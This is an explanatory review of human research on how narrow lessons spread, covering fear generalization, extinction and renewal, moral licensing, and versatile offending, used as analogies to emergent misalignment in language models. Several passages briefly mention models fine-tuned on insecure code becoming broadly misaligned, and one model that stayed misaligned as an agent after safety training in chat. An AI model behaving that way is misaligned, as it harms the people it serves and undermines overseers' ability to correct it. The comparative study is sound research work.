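Fear is the best-studied case of a narrow lesson spreading in people. After one bad experience with a dog, someone may become afraid of all dogs. The brain learns this fear through plasticity, so if that plasticity is local, a narrow lesson can spread even under a local learning rule.

Researchers study such learning through fear conditioning, in which they pair a neutral cue, such as a tone, with a mild shock until the cue alone causes fear. Similar cues then cause fear too, even though they were never paired with a shock. Psychologists call this generalization. A plot of fear against a cue's similarity to the original is called a generalization gradient, and a flatter gradient means the lesson has spread further.

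### Measuring the gradient with rings

*Generalization of conditioned fear-potentiated startle in humans* (Lissek, Biggs and colleagues, 2008) measured this gradient in 20 healthy adults. The cues were ten rings on a screen, from 5.1 to 11.9 centimetres across. For half the participants, the largest ring came with a shock to the wrist and the smallest was always safe, and for the other half the two rings were swapped.

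During training, participants saw only these two rings, and the shock came with 9 of 12 presentations of the danger ring. After a ten-minute break, they saw all ten rings. The researchers measured fear by playing sudden bursts of loud noise and recording the muscle under the left eye, because people blink harder at such noise when they are afraid.

The table gives the ring sizes for participants who learned to fear the largest ring. For each ring, spread is the rise in the blink response above its level for the safe ring, divided by the same rise for the danger ring.

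| Ring | Diameter | Blink response (microvolts) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger ring | 11.9 cm | 32.8 | 1 |
| Closest two | 10.4–11.2 cm | 26.7 | 0.63 |
| Next two | 8.9–9.7 cm | 21.9 | 0.35 |
| Next two | 7.4–8.1 cm | 18.6 | 0.15 |
| Furthest two | 5.8–6.6 cm | 19.8 | 0.22 |
| Safe ring | 5.1 cm | 16.1 | 0 |

The rise was statistically significant only for the closest two rings. It narrowly missed significance for the next two, and the remaining four did not differ reliably from the safe ring. Participants' ratings of shock risk followed a similar slope.

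In healthy people, the fear spread to similar rings but was weaker for rings that were less similar. The safe ring probably made this gradient steeper, because participants learned from it where the danger ended.

### Flatter gradients in anxious people

The same rings can show whether fear spreads further in anxious people. *Overgeneralization of Conditioned Fear as a Pathogenic Marker of Panic Disorder* compared 19 patients with panic disorder to 19 healthy people and found that fear generalized more strongly in the patients. *Generalization of Conditioned Fear and Obsessive-Compulsive Traits* reports a similar pattern in people who tend to overestimate threat.

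Across many studies, the difference is small. *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value* (Reinhart, Hutterer and colleagues, 2026) describes the increase in patients with anxiety disorders as modest but consistent in meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. *The relation between anxious personality traits and fear generalization in healthy subjects* (Sep, Steenmeijer and Kennis, 2019) found a correlation of 0.19 between an anxious personality and fear generalization across 18 studies and 1,310 healthy people. An anxious personality therefore accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how far fear spreads.

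Fear can be stronger without spreading more broadly. Reinhart and colleagues cite a study in which anxious adolescents reacted more strongly overall than their peers but had similar generalization patterns.

The results for trauma are also mixed. *Fear learning circuitry is biased toward generalization of fear associations* (2015) compared brain scans of 32 veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 35 who had experienced trauma but were without it, and found a bias towards generalization in those with PTSD. But according to Reinhart and colleagues, people who had experienced childhood adversity showed the same generalization patterns as people who had not. They distinguished less between danger and safety cues, but this was because they reacted less to the danger cue, not because they feared the safety cue more.

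It is also unclear whether broad generalization leads to later illness. In one study that Reinhart and colleagues cite, people who expected danger from cues resembling a safe one had more PTSD symptoms two years later. In another, students whose fear generalized more had more anxiety symptoms after six months. But *Predicting Emotional Distress, Based on Acquisition, Extinction, Avoidance, and Generalization Learning* found no link between generalization and distress over a similar period.

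### Spread through concepts

Insecure code and bad medical advice do not look alike the way rings of similar size do, so category conditioning is a closer comparison. The psychologist Joseph Dunsmoor and colleagues used it to test whether fear also spreads between things related in meaning. They showed people pictures of animals and tools, and gave shocks with some of the pictures from one category. People came to fear other members of that category too. *Words putting pain in motion* describes the same effect with painful stimulation. After some kinds of tool were paired with pain, people also feared tools that had not been.

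A hammer and a saw look little alike, so the fear must have spread through something people already knew about tools. Dunsmoor and Gregory Murphy later found that fear spread more readily from typical members of a category to unusual ones than the reverse.

Researchers can also create a new category from nonsense words or shapes that do not look alike. People learn through feedback which items belong together, and the researchers then pair one item with something unpleasant. If fear spreads to the others, neither their appearance nor prior knowledge can explain it. *The effect of typicality training on costly safety behavior generalization* applies the idea of category-based spread to behavior, studying actions that avoid a threat but require the person to give something up.

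Outside the laboratory, fear can spread across a very broad category of situations. *Predicting Emotional Distress* gives the example of someone who fails exams and then becomes anxious about class discussions and even preparing for a driving test. These situations look different but all involve being judged.

### Trauma and beliefs about the world

Trauma can go further and change what a person believes about the world in general. DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, lists exaggerated negative beliefs among the symptoms of PTSD, for example that no one can be trusted, that the world is completely dangerous, or that one is a bad person. Someone who comes to believe that no one can be trusted after an assault by one stranger will treat friends and colleagues differently too.

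Psychologists call such interpretations trauma-related appraisals. A common questionnaire, which Edna Foa and colleagues published in 1999, measures negative views of oneself and the world, and self-blame. People with PTSD score higher on it than people who have experienced trauma without developing the disorder.

This correlation is weaker evidence of spread than it seems. Negative beliefs now count towards the diagnosis, so some of the correlation is built in. People who already distrusted others may also be more likely to develop PTSD after a trauma. A study would have to measure beliefs before the trauma to show that the trauma changed them.

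Trauma also doesn't usually cause lasting change on this scale. About 75% of adults experience a traumatic event at some point, and up to about 8% of those exposed develop PTSD. Some of the others may still become more cautious or less trusting without having the several kinds of symptom that a diagnosis requires.

### Stress and the size of the memory

In *Stress disrupts engram ensembles in lateral amygdala to generalize threat memory*, Lesuis, Park and colleagues (2024) found that stress in mice makes more neurons in the lateral amygdala join the engram that stores a threat. This suggests one reason why fear sometimes spreads so far.

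Researchers restrained mice for 30 minutes, then immediately trained them with two sounds. Pips at 7.5 kilohertz came with a foot shock, and a steady tone at 2.8 kilohertz did not. Unstressed mice later froze much more at the pips than at the safe tone, while stressed mice froze equally at both. If freezing before training was close to zero, the stressed mice had a spread of 1.

An injection of corticosterone, the main stress hormone in mice, had the same effect as restraint. The dose that worked best flattened the gradient, but the only safe sounds that made the mice freeze were those close to the dangerous one.

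Lesuis and colleagues labelled the neurons that were active during training and during each test. In mice given the hormone, more neurons were active during training. The safe tone later reactivated many of these neurons in treated mice but very few in untreated mice.

In another experiment, the researchers used light to excite a small random set of neurons just before training, which made those neurons likely to become part of the engram. When they silenced the same neurons during the test, untreated mice froze much less. Mice that had received the hormone still froze a good deal, because other neurons had also become part of the engram.

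The extra neurons join because stress weakens the inhibition that usually keeps them out:

1. The hormone raises the level of anandamide, a molecule that the brain makes and that acts on the same receptors as cannabis.
2. Anandamide reduces the output of a group of inhibitory neurons.
3. With less inhibition, more neurons are active during the shock and become part of the engram.

Blocking any of these steps made the memory specific. Activating the inhibitory neurons during training worked, and so did reducing the number of cannabinoid receptors on them. Two drugs also worked when researchers injected them into the body instead of the brain: mifepristone, an approved medicine that blocks the hormone's receptor, and LEI-401, an experimental drug that stops the brain from making anandamide. Most of these treatments acted before or during training, so they prevented a broad memory and may not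 be able to narrow an existing one.

Suppressing the inhibitory neurons broadened the memory even without the hormone. This changes how many neurons take part in a lesson but, as far as anyone knows, not the formula for changing each synapse. The result fits the earlier calculation that spread grows with the share of active units. In the brain, that share depends on the animal's state when it learns.

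Lesuis and colleagues tested only one kind of short-term stress and only unpleasant memories. Other kinds of stress may work differently. *Early-life stress induces persistent astrocyte dysfunction associated with fear generalisation* also found less precise fear memories in mice, but linked this imprecision to astrocytes, which are non-neuronal support cells. In *Chronic stress enhances threat responding and impacts fear extinction*, mice under long-term stress kept reacting to a threat, yet fewer neurons in the lateral amygdala were active after extinction, the training that normally reduces fear.

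The one comparable human test here found no effect. In *Pre-Learning Stress That Is Temporally Removed from Acquisition Impairs Fear Learning*, people were stressed 30 minutes before fear conditioning, and their blink responses the next day showed an ordinary gradient. The 30-minute gap may matter, because the restraint in the mouse experiment ended just before training.

### Why safety stays in one place

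In extinction, the researcher presents a cue repeatedly without the shock until the animal's fear fades. Exposure therapy for phobias works in a similar way. The animal learns that the cue is now safe, but this lesson often stays tied to the place where it was learned, so brains do not simply spread every lesson.

The psychologist Mark Bouton and colleagues showed this in rats, using chambers with different floors, walls and smells. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes the two main designs. In one, the rats learn to fear a cue in chamber A, undergo extinction in chamber B and then return to A, where the fear comes back. In the other, the rats are finally tested in a third chamber, C, and the fear comes back there too. This return of fear is called renewal.

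The effect of location on extinguished fear can be large. *Central amygdala micro-circuits mediate fear extinction* tested four mice a week after successful extinction. The mice froze 32.5% of the time during the tone in the extinction chamber, but 73.0% of the time in the chamber where they had received the shocks. They were also more afraid of the shock chamber itself, but the tone still raised freezing by about 38 percentage points there, compared with 11 in the extinction chamber.

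Extinction evidently does not erase the original lesson. According to *Exposure Therapy for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, it adds a competing one, and context helps determine which applies.

#### Renewal in a one-layer network

A network with one layer of weights can produce renewal under the delta rule. Suppose it has one input for the tone and one for each chamber, and its output is the amount of fear. All weights start at zero. Training in A with a target of 1 raises the weights for the tone and for A to 0.5 each. Extinction in B starts from a fear of 0.5 and lowers the weights for the tone and for B by 0.25 each.

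| Chamber | Fear of the tone after training in A | Fear of the tone after extinction in B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Training in A raised fear in C by half as much as in A, and extinction in B lowered fear in C by half as much as in B, so the two lessons spread equally. Yet the animal ends up safe in B and still afraid in A and C. Even when a corrective lesson spreads as much as the original, some of the original remains wherever the correction did not take place.

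The network is too simple, because it makes chamber B reduce fear of any cue. But it shows that renewal can occur without a special rule for danger or a learning rule other than backpropagation, which in a single layer is the same as the delta rule. Language models trained by backpropagation can behave somewhat like the rats. For example, MacDiarmid and colleagues' model stayed misaligned as an agent after safety training in chat.

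#### Does fear really spread further than safety?

There may also be a real difference in how far fear and its extinction spread. *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction* cites earlier work showing that fear generalizes easily to similar-looking cues, while extinction does not. Wong (2025), in *Spreading the reduction of fear*, treats this as a central problem for therapy, since a patient who has lost the fear of one spider in a clinic also needs to cope with others at home.

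However, learned safety can sometimes spread a long way. In *Do oral contraceptives modulate the effects of stress induction*, people who had exposure therapy for spiders also became more willing to approach cockroaches. This repeated an earlier finding by the same team. The study had no untreated group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking the test twice. The researchers suggest that success with the spider may have made people more confident in general.

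### Unequal costs of error

A common explanation for why fear spreads further than safety is that ignoring a real predator can be fatal, while fleeing from a harmless noise wastes only a little energy. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares this to a smoke detector, which is worth having even if it often goes off for burnt toast.

Suppose an attack costs an animal as much as 100 missed meals. If p is the chance of an attack at a feeding place, the animal should stay away when

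p × 100 > (1 − p) × 1

This is true whenever p is above about 1%. Now suppose the chance is 60% where a predator last attacked and halves with every 100 metres. The animal should avoid everything within 500 metres, where the chance is still 1.9%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, it should avoid only places where the chance is above 50%, which includes the spot itself but not places 100 metres away. The animal has learned the same thing in both cases, but it avoids a much wider area when one mistake is much worse than the other.

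By the same calculation, a lesson about safety should apply mainly to the place where it was learned. Many safe visits to one place may bring the estimated risk there below 1%, while the risk somewhere less familiar remains at 5%. The animal should return to the first place and keep avoiding the second. Caution is useful only up to a point, because an animal that stopped looking for food altogether would also be worse off, as Lesuis and colleagues point out.

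The consequences of mistakes cannot be the whole explanation. They can predict what an animal should do given its estimate of the danger, but people in the ring experiment also gave higher estimates of the danger itself for rings close to the danger ring. Renewal also occurs in tasks without a fear component, where *Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus Participates in Mediating the Renewal Effect* reports that 45% to 65% of people typically show it. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* notes that renewal occurs in learning about rewards as well as threats, and in pigeons and rodents as well as humans.

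Bouton's own explanation depends more on the order of the lessons. If a cue has only ever meant one thing, the animal doesn't need to consider the context. Once the cue has a second meaning, the context helps show which one applies. On this account, the first lesson tends to be general and the second tends to be an exception, whether or not either involves danger. The difference could then be larger for fear, because missing a danger and fearing a safe cue do unequal harm.

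How well fear represents other human lessons depends on which explanation for its spread matters more. If evolution made fear broad because missing a threat is so dangerous, a habit such as cutting corners at work might spread much less. But order and existing concepts should affect almost any lesson. The fear experiments show that a brain can spread a lesson widely, but not how often it does so when the lesson is about how to treat other people.

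## How one moral act affects later conduct

Emergent misalignment changes how a model treats people, so the closest human experiments are about moral conduct rather than fear, which is a lesson about danger. Researchers get someone to do one good or bad thing, then measure a second choice that seems unrelated. A control group first does something neutral, or nothing, so a reliable difference between the groups' second choices must come from the first act.

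A moral act could make similar acts more or less likely later. Someone who has just helped a stranger might help again, which psychologists call consistency, or might feel entitled to be selfish, which they call licensing. After a bad act, people might behave badly again or try to make up for it. Of these patterns, only a bad act that leads to other bad acts would resemble emergent misalignment.

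### Inferring character from one's own behaviour

In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request is meant to make people more likely to agree to a large one. They asked Californian householders to display a small sign or sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, a different person asked them to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn.

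| First request | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Small sign about safe driving | 76% |
| Petition about safe driving | 48% |
| Small sign about keeping California beautiful | 48% |
| Petition about keeping California beautiful | 47% |

The petition about California's beauty differed from the large sign in both topic and task, yet it raised agreement by 31 percentage points. The small sign about safe driving raised it by 59. If the small sign counts as the lesson's own domain, the spread is the ratio of these two increases, about 0.52. This figure is very rough because each group had only about 20 to 25 people.

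Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small request may come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. The psychologist Daryl Bem developed this idea into self-perception theory, which holds that people partly infer their own attitudes from what they do, as an outsider would. This closely resembles the inference account of emergent misalignment, except that people are drawing conclusions about themselves rather than about the author of a text.

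### Changing an attitude to fit an act

Cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger proposed in 1957, is the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. Someone who has argued for a policy they dislike can reduce the discomfort by coming to dislike the policy less. The effect should be stronger when the person chose to make the argument, because they can't blame anyone else for it.

Croyle and Cooper tested this in 1983 with 30 people who opposed a ban on alcohol on campus. One group was reminded that taking part was voluntary and then wrote in favour of the ban, another was instructed to write in favour of it, and a third wrote against it. The first group's attitudes changed most. The effect size, Cohen's d (the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation), was 2.40. If scores followed a bell curve, this would put the average member of one group above 99% of the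 other. Effects this large are rare in psychology, and each group had only ten people.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. People who wrote against their own view changed their attitudes more than people who wrote about something neutral. Cognitive dissonance theory mainly predicted that attitudes would change more when researchers stressed that the essay was voluntary, but this made no significant difference. The writers may simply have found their own arguments persuasive.

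Critics replied that even the participants under instruction felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. In *When Replication Fails* (2024), Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues cite nine earlier studies in which such participants felt even freer, but which researchers still took as support for dissonance theory. They do not claim to have disproved the theory, which other kinds of experiment also test. But most of the earlier studies they list had fewer than 30 people per condition, so those results are weak evidence against a null result from thousands of participants.

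Even a successful replication would not have shown much about spread, because the experiment measured attitudes only on the essay's topic.

### Good deeds as excuses

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported in 2001 that a moral act can make people less likely to act consistently with it later. They gave some participants a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements, then asked all participants who would suit a job in a workplace that seemed hostile to women or to Black people. Those who had rejected the statements were more willing to say that the job suited a man or a White person better.

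There are two main explanations. On the "moral credits" account, a good deed gives a person moral credit that offsets a later lapse. On the "moral credentials" account, the good deed changes how the later act looks. For example, someone who has just shown that they are not sexist can prefer a man for a job without seeming sexist to themselves or others.

The original effect had a d of 0.87, which would put the average participant with credentials above about 81% of the control group. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later replication across many laboratories, with nearly 3,300 people, found a d of 0.15. That would put the average participant with credentials above only 56% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

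### Pooling the studies

Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an average licensing effect of 0.31. Published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones. The average may therefore be too high, because researchers may have published mainly their successes.

One way to correct for this is to look at how the effect changes with a study's precision. Small studies are imprecise, so only their largest effects are statistically significant and easy to publish. The correction fits a line through the results:

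effect = a + b × standard error

The value of a is the effect expected from a perfectly precise study. For experiments that tested whether a good act leads to bad behaviour, Ferguson and colleagues found an a of −0.04 and a b of 1.34. The line predicts an effect of 0.23 in a study of about 100 people, where the standard error is around 0.2. It predicts an effect of 0.03 in a study of 1,600 people, where the standard error is around 0.05.

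Kuper and Bott (2019) applied this kind of correction to earlier licensing data in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, and the average effect fell to −0.05. A second method, which estimates how many non-significant results are missing, gave 0.18. They thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high.

#### Good and bad first acts

Blanken and colleagues left out studies whose authors had not predicted licensing, including those on the foot-in-the-door effect. Ferguson and colleagues included those studies and also experiments that began with a bad act, for a total of 349 results from about 45,000 participants. The table gives their averages as Hedges' g, which is almost the same as d.

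| First act | Later behaviour | Average effect | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad, such as cheating | 0.25 towards more of it | About 0 |
| Agreeing to a small request for help | Agreeing to a larger one | 0.44 towards more of it | 0.47 |
| Other good acts | Good, such as giving to charity | About 0 | Not calculated |
| Bad | Good | 0.27 towards more of it | 0 to 0.12 |
| Bad | Bad | About 0 | Not calculated |

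An effect of 0.25 is modest and would raise a cheating rate of 30% to about 39%. Ferguson and colleagues advise against treating the corrected figures as exact, but they think the true effects are probably smaller than the uncorrected ones.

The foot-in-the-door effect is the only one in the table that remained after correction. However, both acts in these studies were kinds of helping, so the second was usually similar to the first. The studies were also small, and Ferguson and colleagues knew of no large replication.

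The last row matters most for the comparison with language models. On average, one bad act did not lead to others, but this average comes from only 18 results, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.28 towards more bad behaviour to 0.24 towards less. If 30% of people would normally cheat, the rate after an earlier bad act could be from about 22% to 40%. The experiments therefore do not support the kind of spread seen in language models, but they cannot rule out a moderate one.

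Many of the bad acts were also very mild. In some experiments, the "bad act" was refusing a large request for help, and the later "good act" was agreeing to a smaller one. People may agree to the smaller request because it seems like a reasonable compromise, without feeling that they have done anything wrong.

### New replications

A correction can only estimate what is missing from the published record. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, avoided the problem by collecting new data. They drew a random sample of licensing studies that could run online, registered their plans in advance and repeated each study with 2.5 times the original number of participants.

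| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% is two of the 25 findings, and one of those was only marginally significant. The five findings that showed consistency concerned charity and the environment. If the replications measured the true effects, the typical original study had only about an 11% chance of detecting its effect.

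Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated another of Monin and Miller's experiments with 932 people. Participants first chose between job applicants, and in some groups the strongest applicant was Black or a woman. The choice had almost no effect on later preferences about ethnicity (d between 0.02 and 0.08). For gender, the effect was reversed (d between −0.50 and −0.38). People who had first been able to choose a woman were less inclined to favour a man afterwards.

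#### Licensing in front of an audience

Most of these replications took place online, and Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* that this is why the replications failed. On their account, people who have earned a good reputation can behave slightly worse in front of others without losing it, but this doesn't apply to someone alone at a computer, who has no audience to impress.

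Rotella and colleagues combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants to study moral licensing, in which people behave less morally after doing something good. The effect was much larger when someone could see what participants did (effect size 0.65) than when no one could (0.13). After correction for publication bias, it was 0.51 for observed participants and about zero for unobserved ones.

The figure for observed participants comes from only 11 results from 546 people, and its uncertainty interval runs from 0 to 0.79. The experiments also differed in other ways, so being watched may not be the cause. If licensing depends on reputation, it should weaken when the two acts appear to have different audiences. Ferguson and colleagues tested this and found no clear difference.

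If Rotella and colleagues are right, licensing is weak evidence about learning. A lesson that changed a person's general tendencies should also affect what they do in private, so behaviour that changes only in front of an audience looks more like a strategy for managing other people's opinions.

### How similar the two acts are

Fear usually weakens as a cue becomes less like the original danger. If one moral act changes later conduct through overlapping representations, it should likewise affect similar acts more than dissimilar ones.

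The licensing studies show no such pattern. In Ferguson and colleagues' analysis, a good act led to licensing when the second act was in a different domain, but had no clear effect when it was in the same one. This difference disappeared once they accounted for other features of the experiments. Rotella and colleagues also found no effect of domain. Xiao and colleagues tested it directly by checking whether choosing a Black applicant affected later preferences about gender, and found no evidence that domain mattered.

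These tests are crude because they sort acts into broad categories such as "environment" or "cheating". The effect is also near zero, which leaves little for similarity to change. Still, the tests show no sign of the smooth gradient that researchers found with rings and sounds.

### How people interpret what they did

Experiments using the same kind of writing task have found opposite effects. In one, people who wrote about their own good qualities then gave less to charity, an effect called moral licensing. In another, people who did this kind of writing became more helpful. *Three attempts to replicate the moral licensing effect* reports three repeats of the first experiment, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, none of which found licensing.

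Mullen and Monin (2016), in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, suggest that whether people behave consistently after a moral act, or treat it as license to behave worse, depends on how they think about the act. Those who connect it with their values tend to stay consistent, while those who think concretely about what they did tend towards licensing. Ferguson and colleagues describe an experiment that found this pattern with bad acts. People who recalled something unethical they had done and thought about it in terms of moral values gave away less money and cheated more than people who recalled something neutral. Those who thought about its immediate consequences gave away more and cheated less.

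Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable difference between experiments in which the good first act focused on identity and those in which it focused on behaviour. That may be because instructions are a poor guide to what participants are thinking. Framing did matter in some of the experiments that gave insecure code an educational purpose.

The same act can also take on a different meaning for participants over time. Štěpán Bahník, who reviewed Xiao and colleagues' replication, raised this possibility in comments published with Chambers (2024), *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*. Participants twenty years ago may have felt that they were choosing a Black or female applicant despite the person's race or sex, while participants today may feel that they are choosing the applicant because of it. Neither study asked participants about this, so it remains a guess.

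### One act, tested minutes later

Ferguson and colleagues included only experiments that measured both acts in the same session, because anything a person does between sessions could affect the result. Their averages therefore describe what happens within minutes or hours. Freedman and Fraser's two-week gap is unusual in this literature.

A participant who has just done something generous remembers it and can use it as a reason for the next decision. That requires a memory of the event, but not a lasting change in the connections that produce generous or selfish behaviour.

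Participants also perform, recall or merely imagine just one act, whereas fine-tuning repeats a lesson over thousands of examples. The experiments rarely measure how much the first act changed behaviour in its own domain, so researchers usually cannot calculate spread as a ratio. The results are better evidence about how people reason from their recent behaviour than about how the brain's learning rule acts on a practised habit.

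### Small lies that grow

Repeated acts resemble fine-tuning more closely. In a 2016 experiment by Neil Garrett and colleagues, 80 people advised a partner on how much money was in a jar of coins. The participants had a better view of the jar, and in some rounds they earned more if the partner guessed too high. Their exaggerations grew during the task when lying benefited them, but not when it helped only the partner at the participants' expense.

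Twenty-five participants did the task in a brain scanner. The amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less to self-serving lies as they were repeated. A larger drop in response from one lie to the next predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the following decision. Garrett and colleagues suggest that lying normally causes an unpleasant feeling that holds people back, and that this feeling fades as people get used to lying.

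The brain data are correlational, so other explanations are possible. For example, the amygdala response may have weakened because participants learned that nothing bad happened when they lied.

The experiment also used only one task, so it shows that a bad habit can strengthen within one domain but not that it spreads to others. Garrett and colleagues' explanation suggests a way to test whether it spreads. If people lose a general discomfort about dishonesty, those who have lied repeatedly about coins should also be more willing to keep extra change from a shop or cheat on a test. Their behaviour elsewhere should stay the same if they only get used to this particular lie.

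### Offenders who do not specialise

Outside the laboratory, people who do one bad thing often do others. In 1972, Marvin Wolfgang, Robert Figlio and Thorsten Sellin published a study of nearly 10,000 boys born in 1945 who lived in Philadelphia from the age of 10 to 18. Among boys with several offences, the type of one offence was a poor predictor of the type of the next. Later research found some specialisation, but criminologists generally agree that most frequent offenders commit several kinds of crime. Someone convicted of burglary may also have convictions for assault, drug offences and dangerous driving.

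Versatile offending, in which one person commits many kinds of crime, does not show that one offence causes the others, although it looks like the human version of emergent misalignment. Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi argued in 1990 that it comes from low self-control, which develops in childhood and makes many kinds of crime more likely. This shared cause can produce a strong correlation between offences even if none causes another. As an invented example, suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, stealing has no effect on whether anyone commits an assault.

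| Group | People | Chance of stealing | Chance of assault | Expected thieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low self-control | 100 | 50% | 40% | 50 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 2% | 1% | 18 |

About 20 of the 68 thieves (30%) commit an assault, compared with about 29 of the other 932 people (3%). Thieves are almost ten times as likely to commit an assault, although no one has learned anything from stealing.

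Following the same people over time helps only partly, because the differences between them may have existed before the first recorded offence. Even when one offence does lead to another, the reason may not be a lesson that spreads. After a conviction, people may lose their jobs or meet other offenders in prison, and the police may watch them more closely. Criminal records can therefore show that bad conduct tends to be broad, but not that a narrow lesson made it broad. Researchers cannot assign people to commit burglary, but in fine-tuning experiments they can avoid these problems by starting with identical copies of a model and changing only the training data.
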